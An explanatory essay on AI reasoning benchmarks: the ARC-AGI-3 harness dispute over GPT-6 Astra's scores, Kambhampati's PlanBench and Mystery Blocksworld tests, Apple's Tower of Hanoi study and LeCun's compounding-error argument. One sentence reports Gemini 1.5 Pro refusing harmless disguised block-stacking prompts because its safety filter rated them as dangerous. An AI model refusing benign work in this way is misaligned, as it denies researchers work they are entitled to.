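ARC Prize examined the recorded games to see why models failed. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists the skills needed, including abandoning a wrong assumption and applying what a player learns on one level to the next. According to ARC Prize's notes on Claude Opus 4.8, reposted by Backlist, the model described the games in terms of objects and systems, while its predecessor had described pictures. Opus 4.8 succeeded on some early levels but scored only 1.5%.

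### The harness dispute

The two Astra scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. Here it sends the model the game state, receives an action, and repeats. Each action is a separate request, so the harness also determines what the model remembers from earlier turns.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model loses its hidden reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features of the developer's own service. For Astra, OpenAI's service preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it becomes long.

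OpenAI had raised the problem before it released Astra, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company said that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had puzzled it because the same model could finish the video game Pokémon FireRed. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and compaction switched on.

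Chollet largely accepted the argument. He told The Decoder that settings are fair if a developer offers them to all its customers and did not create them for ARC-AGI-3, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". He had drawn the same distinction in March, when the company Symbolica reported a high score with its own harness and he objected in the forum thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* that its prompts were specific to the benchmark. So he did not invent the distinction to deal with OpenAI, and in July it worked against ARC Prize's own test.

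The Standard harness can also be defended. The 2025 design notes named memory as one of the abilities under test, including how a player chooses what to store for later. If the developer's service stores everything automatically, the model no longer has to make that choice. But people playing these games remember their earlier reasoning without effort, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage that human players don't have. ARC Prize's September 2026 description of the test no longer included memory among its four components. That change favours OpenAI's view, although ARC Prize did not present it as a concession.

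ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

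With the Standard harness, Astra did worse and cost more when it reasoned less, because it needed more actions to finish a game. The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter, and Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. There was little hidden reasoning to preserve in that case, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a usable record of the game.

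Constantin's title goes too far, however. With the Standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol and twice as high as Claude Opus 5. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached 38.3% by OpenAI's measurement, far below Astra's 99.9%, so both the harness and the model made a large difference. For comparing Astra with other companies' models, 62.7% is the right figure, since ARC Prize tested those models in the same way. The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do when a customer uses it as OpenAI intends.

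ARC Prize also reported that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. According to R&D World, this figure came from a maximum-effort run with the adapter and counted only the levels Astra completed, on which it averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. The result is striking, but the median is a modest standard, since half of the players did better. Counting actions also leaves out thinking, and a model can reason for thousands of tokens before it acts, while a person may try a few moves just to see what happens.

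According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the state of a game and plan actions. This resembles Chollet's idea of a chain of thought as a program, with notation in place of English sentences. Researchers could test whether the notes produced the good play by changing a rule in them and seeing whether Astra's next moves changed too.

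### How OpenAI used the higher score

OpenAI's argument for its settings holds up well against the questions put to the skeptics. The company published the argument five weeks before Astra's score, any customer can use the settings, and ARC Prize ran the tests. Rival developers have no access to the adapter, as Live Science objects, but they can offer similar features, and Chollet's condition was about access for customers.

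OpenAI's presentation of the score was much worse. Its launch scorecard compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. As the forum commenter intenex noticed, OpenAI estimated in a note to the scorecard that Sol would reach about 30% with Astra's harness. OpenAI therefore disclosed the mismatch, but the chart still exaggerated the improvement. OpenAI had argued in July that the Standard harness understated Sol's ability, yet in September it used the low score to make Astra look better.

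Live Science, citing Fortune, also reports that an early draft of the announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%. Two Stanford researchers attributed this and other shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. ARC Prize's results suggest a simpler explanation for this change. Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI seems to have switched to its best run, which raised the score by only 1.3 points.

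Optimists can move the goalposts too, by making AGI easier to claim. At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a standard that researchers can at least try to test. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that the launch materials did not apply that definition and left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks. Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and no test result could contradict a claim about AGI in that sense.

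### Was the succession principled?

ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 were principled replacements. ARC Prize acknowledged o3-preview's success, had begun both new tests before it published that result, and said what would end the series. Its main factual claim, that ordinary people could do what the models could not, was true when each test appeared, though ARC Prize overstated how easy ARC-AGI-2 was for people. Models could also have scored high from the start, which would have embarrassed the designers.

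ARC Prize may have relaxed one of its standards. TBPN Digest reports that each official ARC-AGI-3 run had a $10,000 cost limit at launch. ARC Prize nevertheless published both of Astra's headline scores as records, although the runs cost $26,098 and $18,817. In December 2024, a $10,000 limit had kept o3-preview's score of 87.5% from qualifying for the public leaderboard.

ARC Prize's handling of ARC-AGI-3 after Astra is more open to criticism. When ARC Prize released its data on human players, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." After Astra beat the median player on nearly every level, Kamradt replied that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and that ARC Prize had made this clear at launch. The two statements are consistent, because passing an easy test can be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient.

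Knoop's forecast is harder to reconcile with ARC Prize's response to Astra. In March, according to TBPN Digest, he expected success on ARC-AGI-3 to signal agents that could work in open-ended, unfamiliar domains. In September, ARC Prize explained that the games were bounded and deterministic, unlike the open-ended real world, though it had known they were bounded when it designed them. If the digest reports him accurately, ARC Prize lowered its estimate of what the test shows after a model did well on it, as critics suspect.

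The stopping rule also supports the optimists more than ARC Prize's repeated denials of AGI suggest. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years and ARC-AGI-2 about one. Astra nearly saturated ARC-AGI-3 in a little over five months with the adapter, though not with the Standard harness. The designers are still finding tasks that fit the rule, but the tasks are lasting less and less time.

ARC-AGI-4 will be harder to defend. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Knoop, after Astra's result, called invention the main remaining gap and said the next benchmark would focus on it. Case and Danger also describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation, though they noted that ARC Prize had published no official release material at the time. Most people can easily invent a new game or a new use for a tool, so a test of that kind of invention would respect the stopping rule. Bauschard also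 mentions a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to train a system only on knowledge from 1910 and see whether it discovers general relativity. Almost everyone would fail that test, so ARC Prize would break its own rule if ARC-AGI-4 required anything like it.

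## Subbarao Kambhampati: "large reasoning models" and tests of planning

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tests planning, which means finding a sequence of legal actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. The group gives the solver every rule, whereas in Chollet's puzzles the solver has to work out a hidden one. Ordinary planning software has solved such problems for decades, and a simple program can check any answer by carrying out the actions one at a time.

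### What he claimed before o1

In 2023 Kambhampati wrote in Communications of the ACM that he had found no compelling reason to believe LLMs reason or plan, in the usual sense of those words. A revised version, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), contrasts databases, which return exactly what was stored in them, with LLMs, which perform approximate retrieval by reconstructing a probable continuation word by word.

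Kambhampati granted that LLMs contain a great deal of knowledge about planning. A model trained on accounts of thousands of weddings can list what a wedding needs. But a plan works only if its steps don't interfere with each other, as they would if the florist and the caterer needed the same room at the same hour. He thought that many papers crediting LLMs with planning had used tasks without such conflicts, or had relied on people to resolve them.

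He also doubted two popular ways of helping an LLM to plan. He argued that training it further on solved planning problems would only turn planning into another kind of retrieval. If a person prompted it to think again, the person might be steering it toward an answer they already knew. He compared this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

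Kambhampati favoured an arrangement he called LLM-Modulo, which pairs an LLM with a separate program that checks plans. The LLM proposes a plan, the checker reports any errors, and the LLM tries again. The system outputs a plan only after the checker has approved it, so the LLM's bad guesses do no harm. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his co-authors presented this as a middle position between too much optimism and too much pessimism about LLMs.

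Kambhampati's remark about further training was the riskiest part of his position. If training on planning problems can only improve retrieval, no trained model could count as a planner, whatever its score. He needed a test that could distinguish planning from retrieval, and his group already had one.

### A Blocksworld problem, plain and disguised

The group began testing GPT-3 in the summer of 2022 and built a benchmark called PlanBench. Valmeekam (2022) explained in *PlanBench* that most claims about planning by LLMs were based on common-sense tasks, where it is hard to tell whether a model is planning or drawing on world knowledge.

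The best-known PlanBench problems come from Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks around a table. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In one problem, a blue block sits on an orange block, and a red block and a yellow block sit separately on the table. The goal is to put the orange block on the blue one. The hand has to move the blue block first, so the shortest plan has four steps.

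"Mystery" Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but uses different words. The group replaced "pick up" with "attack", "unstack" with "feast", and "block b is on block c" with "object b craves object c". The two plans below solve the same problem.

| Step | Plain Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack the blue block from the orange block | Feast object b from object c |
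| 2 | Put the blue block on the table | Succumb object b |
| 3 | Pick up the orange block | Attack object c |
| 4 | Stack the orange block on the blue block | Overcome object c from object b |

The new names don't affect planning software, but a model that relies on recall should do much worse on them, because the internet contains many discussions of stacking blocks and almost none of feasting objects from other objects. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the group reported that GPT-3 solved none of 600 Mystery problems and that a version tuned to follow instructions solved seven.

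One objection is that the disguise itself makes the problems harder. "Attack" and "pain" have strong associations, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery prompts because its safety filter rated them as possibly dangerous. The group also made a version that uses random strings as names, which removes the misleading meanings but is unpleasant to read. A person would probably translate either version back into blocks first, and a model that failed might be able to plan but not to translate.

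The group tested this by giving GPT-4 a key that explained each Mystery term in the language of blocks. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the plain problems but only 10% of the Mystery ones with the key, so translation was not its only difficulty. A different group reported more direct evidence of recall in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), where a model given a renamed Blocksworld tended to ignore the new description and answer with the original block-stacking actions.

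A low score on the disguised problems is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because a model may fail them for several reasons but can hardly pass them by repeating familiar text about blocks.

### The September 2024 results

Within about a week of o1-preview's release, the group had run it on PlanBench. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared it with ten earlier LLMs on problems with three to five blocks. The paper's table also includes two o1-mini scores from that time and one that the group added in October.

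| 600 problems of each kind | Best earlier LLM | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Blocksworld | 62.6% (LLaMA 3.1 405B) | 56.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% (GPT-4) | 19.1% | 52.8% |
| Random strings for names | About 0% | 3.5% | 37.3% |

The most important change is in the lower two rows, where earlier models had made almost no progress in two years. The group invented the random strings for this test, so o1-preview is unlikely to have seen them before, and memorizing more block-stacking problems would not have helped it with the new names. But changing the names lowered its score by 60 points, which would not have happened if it had only been following the rules.

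The group then gave o1-preview 110 larger problems with 6 to 20 blocks, written with their ordinary names in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Each required at least 20 steps, and o1-preview solved 23.6% of them, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. In one answer printed in the paper, for a tower of six blocks, the fourth action puts block b on block c while block e is still on top of c, which is against the rules. Valmeekam and colleagues noted that o1-preview seemed to have a limit on how much it could reason about each problem, which might have lowered its scores.

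Kambhampati and his colleagues also made 100 problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal. In one, block c had to be on block d while block d was on block c. Planning software is useful for showing that something cannot be done, for instance that an attacker has no way into a computer network. o1-preview correctly said that 27% of the impossible problems had no solution, returned an empty plan for 19%, and gave a complete but impossible plan for 54%. It sometimes justified these plans by interpreting the rules too loosely, in one case claiming that block a was "on" block c because it was on a block that was on c. The 27% was an improvement on earlier models, which had almost never recognised an impossible problem. But when random strings replaced the names in the problems, o1-preview also declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

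Fast Downward, a free planning program, solved all of the problems in the table. It took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on the plain problems and 111 seconds on those with random strings. A hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o. These are good reasons not to use o1-preview for stacking blocks, but they aren't evidence about whether it can plan.

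Other researchers reported similarly mixed results in the same month. According to *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024), o1-preview kept track of rules better than earlier models, but its plans became less reliable as problems grew more complex, especially when the problems involved spatial reasoning.

### Where "large reasoning model" came from

Valmeekam and colleagues called o1 a "Large Reasoning Model" (LRM) to distinguish it from LLMs. They wrote that the term was in keeping with OpenAI's own descriptions, and a footnote quotes the passage in which OpenAI announced "a new series of reasoning models" and explained that it was restarting its numbering at 1.

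The term "reasoning model" therefore came from OpenAI, as did the claim that the series was new. Kambhampati's group added "large" and the abbreviation "LRM", making the term a counterpart to "large language model". The group also drew the contrast between the two kinds of model. In the passage quoted, OpenAI did not claim that o1 had stopped being a language model, and in its technical post it called o1 a new large language model.

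The group explained the contrast by suggesting that o1 explored and compared chains of thought while answering, somewhat like AlphaGo choosing moves. It described the model as "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs", but acknowledged that details were sparse and that it could only speculate. Four months later, DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning alone could bring an ordinary LLM to o1's level.

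### How the group's account changed

In October the group published a longer study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024). "Strawberry" was OpenAI's code name for o1. The study added problems about moving packages by truck and plane, and o1-preview solved 94% of them with ordinary names and 52% with random ones. On Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a small grid, o1-preview solved only 12.7% and LLaMA solved none. In the scheduling tests, the smaller o1-mini solved 96% of a set of map-colouring problems on which GPT-4 had scored 16%, but o1-preview solved only 4% of the problems about arranging trips between cities, fewer than an older Gemini model.

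The study's main new result came from putting o1-preview into the LLM-Modulo loop with an external checker.

| Problems | o1-preview alone | o1-preview with a checker | Maximum rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Blocksworld | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 |
| Harder graph colouring | 64% | 94% | 10 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | 10 |

Repeated guessing does not fully explain the gain on the larger Blocksworld problems. If o1-preview had a 23.6% chance on every attempt, regardless of feedback, seven attempts would solve about 85% of the problems, and fewer if some were harder than others. It solved 98.2%, so it probably used the checker's feedback. In 2023, Kambhampati had recommended pairing LLMs with a checker, and the approach worked better with a stronger model. It also made cheap models competitive. On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini with a checker solved 97%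 of the problems, while o1-mini alone solved 94% and cost slightly more.

By April 2025 DeepSeek had published its methods, and the group changed its account of what a reasoning model is. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) wrote that a model such as R1 has the same architecture as any other LLM and produces each token in the same way, but differs in which answers it is likely to give. They kept the term LRM but asked whether such models could "legitimately be called LLMs". They concluded that systems which explore many possibilities at once while answering are different in kind from LLMs, but that R1 is not.

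R1 had done well on the group's tests, solving 97% of plain Blocksworld problems and 42.6% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. It cost $2.07 per hundred problems, a twentieth of o1-preview's price, which weakened the group's earlier complaint about expense.

Kambhampati and colleagues described the training as "compiling reasoning into retrieval". In effect, this moves work from the external checker into the model's weights, so the trained model needs fewer guesses to produce a right answer.

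But the phrase makes a success sound like a failure. A student who practises with an answer key until she no longer needs it has learned to solve the problems, unless she can solve only the ones she practised. Kambhampati and colleagues asked whether reasoning models had moved beyond approximate retrieval. They cited evidence that some of the models' gains came from practice on the benchmarks, and concluded that "the jury is still out".

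A later version of the paper is titled *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, after its most contentious argument, that people should not take a chain of thought for a record of how the model reached its answer. The group tested small models that other researchers had trained on step-by-step records of search algorithms. A program could check every line the models wrote, and many lines were invalid. One model, for instance, removed items from a list that did not contain them. The models still often reached the right answer.

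Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a further experiment from 2025, in which Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones and its performance on a formal task did not fall. Kambhampati calls such text "mumblings". His September 2024 paper contains a small example of a correct step with a wrong explanation, though it comes from an answer rather than a hidden chain of thought. On a problem with random names, o1-preview chose the right first action, lifting one block off another, but wrongly explained that this "reverses the relationship" between them.

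Kambhampati therefore disagrees with Chollet, who thinks of o3's chains of thought as programs that the model runs. A chain of thought isn't really a program if someone can replace its lines with nonsense and still get the right output. But Kambhampati's evidence comes from small models on narrow tasks, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment on o3. The argument also has little bearing on whether the models can plan, because PlanBench scores only the final plan.

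### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

Apple researchers adopted the group's term in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper that Gary Marcus helped to publicise. They compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time: the Tower of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, a river crossing, and a version of Blocksworld.

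On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size. Two of the researchers, Mirzadeh and Farajtabar, repeated this summary in a December 2025 talk, *Beyond Benchmarks*, and added that models can also fail when someone changes the numbers in a question or adds irrelevant details.

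In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The procedure is the same at every size, so the researchers took the collapse as a sign that the models could not follow it reliably.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, by Alex Lawsen, who listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. He later said he had meant the paper as a joke, but two of its objections are serious. The first concerns output limits. If a model needs about ten tokens to write down each move, fifteen disks take over 300,000 tokens, several times what the models could produce in one answer, so failure at that size is not evidence about their reasoning. But ten disks take only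 about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at around that size, so the limit does not explain the whole collapse.

The other objection is that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In each puzzle, pairs of people who could not be left in certain combinations had to cross in a boat that held three. This is impossible with six or more pairs, but the researchers counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure, so a model that correctly said they were impossible would have scored zero. Kambhampati's group had deliberately included impossible problems in its own tests and had given credit for recognising them.

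Other critics questioned what the puzzles could show. Conffab's *The illusion of “The Illusion of Thinking”* (2026), a commentary by someone who does not expect language models to lead to superintelligence, disputes that the Tower of Hanoi is a useful test of reasoning. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* argues that examples of failure cannot prove that models lack the ability to reason, and suggests that models could learn to solve such problems by writing code or working in several passes. Most people who can reason would also make a mistake if they wrote out 1,023 moves by hand.

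The Apple result is still useful as a measurement. It agrees with the September 2024 finding by Kambhampati's group that accuracy dropped steeply with length, even on problems whose rules the model seemed to know. Tests of newer models could show whether this was a permanent limit or a feature of models from that year.

### Planning by frontier models in 2025 and 2026

The strongest evidence comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a 2025 paper by the planning researchers Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, who revised it in 2026 to include newer models. They created 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld, Sokoban, elevator scheduling and planetary rovers. Their Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, while PlanBench's standard ones have at most five. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a program checked every plan. The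 researchers also disguised every problem by replacing its names with random strings.

| System | Plain problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard planning program | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

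DeepSeek-R1 lost about 41% of its successes when the names changed, GPT-5 lost 26%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. Kambhampati had used this drop to expose retrieval, but it has nearly disappeared in the strongest model tested. Plan length was also much less of an obstacle than in 2024. Several models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729.

Gemini's visible reasoning showed that it often recognised disguised problems. For example, it could identify Sokoban from the rules alone, even though every name was a random string. Corrêa and colleagues warn that earlier exposure to these games may have helped it. But it never recognised four of the eight domains, and its total there fell only from 141 to 134. In the four it did recognise, its total fell from 104 to 97, so recognition seems to have made little difference. Identifying Sokoban from a list of meaningless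 symbols is also quite different from retrieving text. In 2024 Kambhampati's group had expected that a model able to combine reasoning steps would translate the Mystery problems and then solve them, which is roughly what Gemini did.

The comparison with planning software favours the models in one respect, because they can use known tricks where general-purpose planners have to search for a solution. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up, which always works and takes little thought. Gemini clearly beat Scorpion Maidu on two domains with repetitive actions, making sandwiches and tightening nuts, but clearly lost on rovers (16 against 31), elevators (36 against 45) and Sokoban (15 against 22). The planning programs also ran on a single processor core with a 30-minute limit and often finished in seconds, while the models needed large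 clusters of specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and conventional planners remain well ahead at that task.

Researchers still disguise the names in planning problems. The prompts in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026) replace names like "stack" with labels like "act3" and tell the model to answer "NO_PLAN" if a problem has no solution.

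### Does the new name protect the old claim?

Kambhampati's group is unusually easy to judge because it set its test before o1 came out. The disguised problems date from 2022 and 2023. The group ran them on o1-preview within days of its release, reported a "quantum improvement", and called the result the first real progress on those problems. The group had also called PlanBench "extensible" in 2022, and a planner that fails when the same game gets longer has a real weakness, so the larger problems that came after o1 were a fair test, even though they could look like raising the standard.

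The name "large reasoning models" is harder to assess. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* responds to a striking success by restating the old claim in its title, and the claim survives only because the successful model is now called something else. The group was at least open about the change. It defined "vanilla" LLMs as large transformers that developers had further trained using human feedback, and applied the old claim to those. Later evidence supports this version of the claim. GPT-4.1, an ordinary LLM that OpenAI released seven months after o1-preview, solved 20 of Corrêa's 360 plain problems and none of the disguised ones. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to reason, solved 205 of the plain problems and 152 of the disguised ones.

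In 2024 Kambhampati's group justified the name "large reasoning model" by claiming that o1 was a fundamentally different kind of model. That justification mostly no longer holds, because the group itself said in 2025 that R1 is built like any other LLM. The name is still useful as a label for a kind of training, but then "LLMs can't plan" is true only of LLMs without that training, a limit missing from the title of the February 2024 paper. Kambhampati did consider further training in 2023, and expected it to improve scores without showing that LLMs could plan. He never wrote that DeepSeek's result had made his slogan too broad, though he came close when he asked whether reasoning models are really LLMs.

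Approximate retrieval is harder to defend as a description of reasoning models. In 2023 Kambhampati could say what would count against it, because a model that only retrieves should fail when the names in a planning problem change. GPT-4's performance collapsed under that test, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's did not. A critic who accepted the first result as evidence for the claim has to accept the second as evidence against it, at least for planning problems with complete and explicit rules. Replying that Gemini has merely compiled its reasoning into retrieval would stretch "retrieval" to include whatever a trained model does well, and no score could then contradict the claim.

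Kambhampati's more practical warnings have lasted better. o1-preview was bad at noticing that a problem was impossible, and Corrêa and colleagues did not test models for this ability. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on about a third of the problems they set. No LLM can guarantee that a plan is correct, so anyone who depends on an LLM's plan should have a separate program check it, as Kambhampati advised in 2023. That advice applies whether or not LLMs can plan. Engineers check human planners' work too, because people can't guarantee a correct plan either.

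## Yann LeCun: the limits of generating text one token at a time

Yann LeCun conceded less after o1 and o3 than Chollet or Kambhampati did. He had objected to autoregressive generation itself, and reasoning models still write one token at a time, so he saw the same main defect in them. The strength of this argument depends on how serious that defect is.

### The compounding-error argument

Six months before OpenAI released o1-preview, LeCun (2024) expressed his objection as a formula in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. Suppose each token has probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is correct only if every token stays inside that set, so the probability of a correct answer is (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

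If *e* is 0.01, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct. At 1,000 tokens (about 750 words), the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Better training only moves the problem to longer answers. If *e* falls to 0.001, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, but a 10,000-token answer has only about a 0.005% chance. On his slide, LeCun called autoregressive LLMs "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

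LeCun had been making this argument since 2023. In posts preserved on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he granted that training on human ratings might reduce *e*, but said the exponential decline would remain as long as models generated text one token at a time.

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a chain that has gone wrong never recovers. On 7 March 2024, three weeks before the Harvard lecture, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), but his Harvard slide omitted this caveat.

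Fridman then in effect asked about the third assumption by suggesting that something might pull the text back toward the truth. LeCun disagreed, arguing that developers can train a model on only a tiny fraction of the questions people might ask. That may be true, but this argument is about unfamiliar questions rather than long answers.

LeCun gave Fridman a second reason for doubting that LLMs could reason. An LLM does the same amount of computation for every token, so the total depends on the length of the answer, not the difficulty of the question. People, by contrast, think longer about harder problems. He expected systems that plan an answer before giving it to appear over the next few years, with a design extremely different from that of autoregressive LLMs.

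### What happens when a chain can recover

Suppose that at each token, a chain of thought that is on track has a probability *e* of going wrong, and one that has gone wrong has a probability *r* of getting back on track. In the long run, as many chains recover at each token as go wrong. If *p* is the share of chains on track, then p × e = (1 − p) × r, which gives p = r/(e + r). With *e* at 0.01 and *r* at 0.1, *p* is 0.1/0.11, or about 91%.

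| Chance of recovery per token (*r*), with *e* = 0.01 | On track after 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens | After 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LeCun's formula) | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0% |
| 0.001 | 39% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 91% | 91% |

If a model has any chance of recovering from an error, the probability that it is on track eventually levels off, and the length of the answer no longer matters. That level depends on how *r* compares with *e*. A model that needs a thousand tokens on average to recover (*r* = 0.001) is on track 91% of the time if it goes wrong once in ten thousand tokens (*e* = 0.0001).

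Reasoning models recover in this way when they backtrack. When DeepSeek's R1-Zero abandoned a solution and started again from the original equation, the bad lines stayed in the text, but the model did not build on them. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, an early forum reply to LeCun, had already pointed out that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong estimate, revise it and finish with the right answer.

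Reinforcement learning probably raises *r*. People mostly publish finished work with the false starts removed, so a model trained only to imitate text sees few examples of someone noticing and correcting a mistake. A model trained on its own attempts makes plenty of mistakes that it can practise correcting. If it is rewarded only for the final answer, a chain that recovers from a mistake gets the same reward as one that never went wrong.

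LeCun could reply that a chain that recovers from an error never left the set of correct answers, because a correct answer could still be reached. This keeps the formula valid, but *e* then means the chance that a token makes a correct answer unreachable. There is no reason to think that this chance is near 1% or the same at every position, and without those assumptions the formula doesn't predict failure at any particular length.

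Recovery also has limits. A model can check its solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but if it writes the wrong birth date in a biography, the text may contain nothing that contradicts the date. Some mistakes are permanent, such as sending a confidential email to the wrong person. LeCun's formula correctly describes mistakes of this kind. If a software agent has a 0.1% chance of making a permanent mistake at each action, it will get through 1,000 actions without one only 37% of the time.

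### How errors spread in practice

Researchers have measured recovery directly by inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that all the models tested showed some ability to correct the inserted errors, including ordinary LLMs not advertised as able to do so. All of them except DeepSeek-R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. On one set of mathematics problems, two ordinary LLMs, Qwen 2.5 72B and LLaMA 3.3 70B, recovered about as well as the reasoning model QwQ. So the assumption that errors are permanent was already false for ordinary LLMs of the o1 period, though recovery was far from certain.

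Long chains of thought also suggest that models can recover from errors. o3-preview's attempts at ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles averaged about 55,800 tokens. If every error were permanent, a chain of that length would have a 50% chance of reaching a correct answer only if *e*, the chance of an error at each token, were about one in 80,000. The chains that developers have published contain mistakes followed by corrections, so it is more plausible that models recover from errors than that they almost never make them.

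A plan is a harder test, because a checker carries out every action in it and accepts no corrections. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. If each step had a 1% chance of being illegal, the chance of producing a valid plan that long would be about three in a hundred million. GPT-5 could work on the plan and correct mistakes in its chain of thought before writing it out. One long plan doesn't establish an error rate, though, and GPT-5 failed on many of the other problems.

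The best evidence for LeCun from this period is Apple's study of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which reasoning models failed completely above a certain number of disks. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so if every move carried the same small chance of an error the model could not correct, its success rate would drop sharply as disks were added. With a 0.1% chance of error per move, a model would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Compounding errors can therefore explain the failures at ten disks, which the limit on output length could not.

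Feedback improves the results. Kambhampati's group found that o1-preview solved nearly all of the larger block-stacking problems when it had an external checker. Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games see the effect of each action, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all of the games with OpenAI's adapter. Miranda similarly argues that the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with a verifier and the same models without one. He proposes measuring success at many lengths to see whether LeCun's formula or one that includes recovery fits better, but reports no results.

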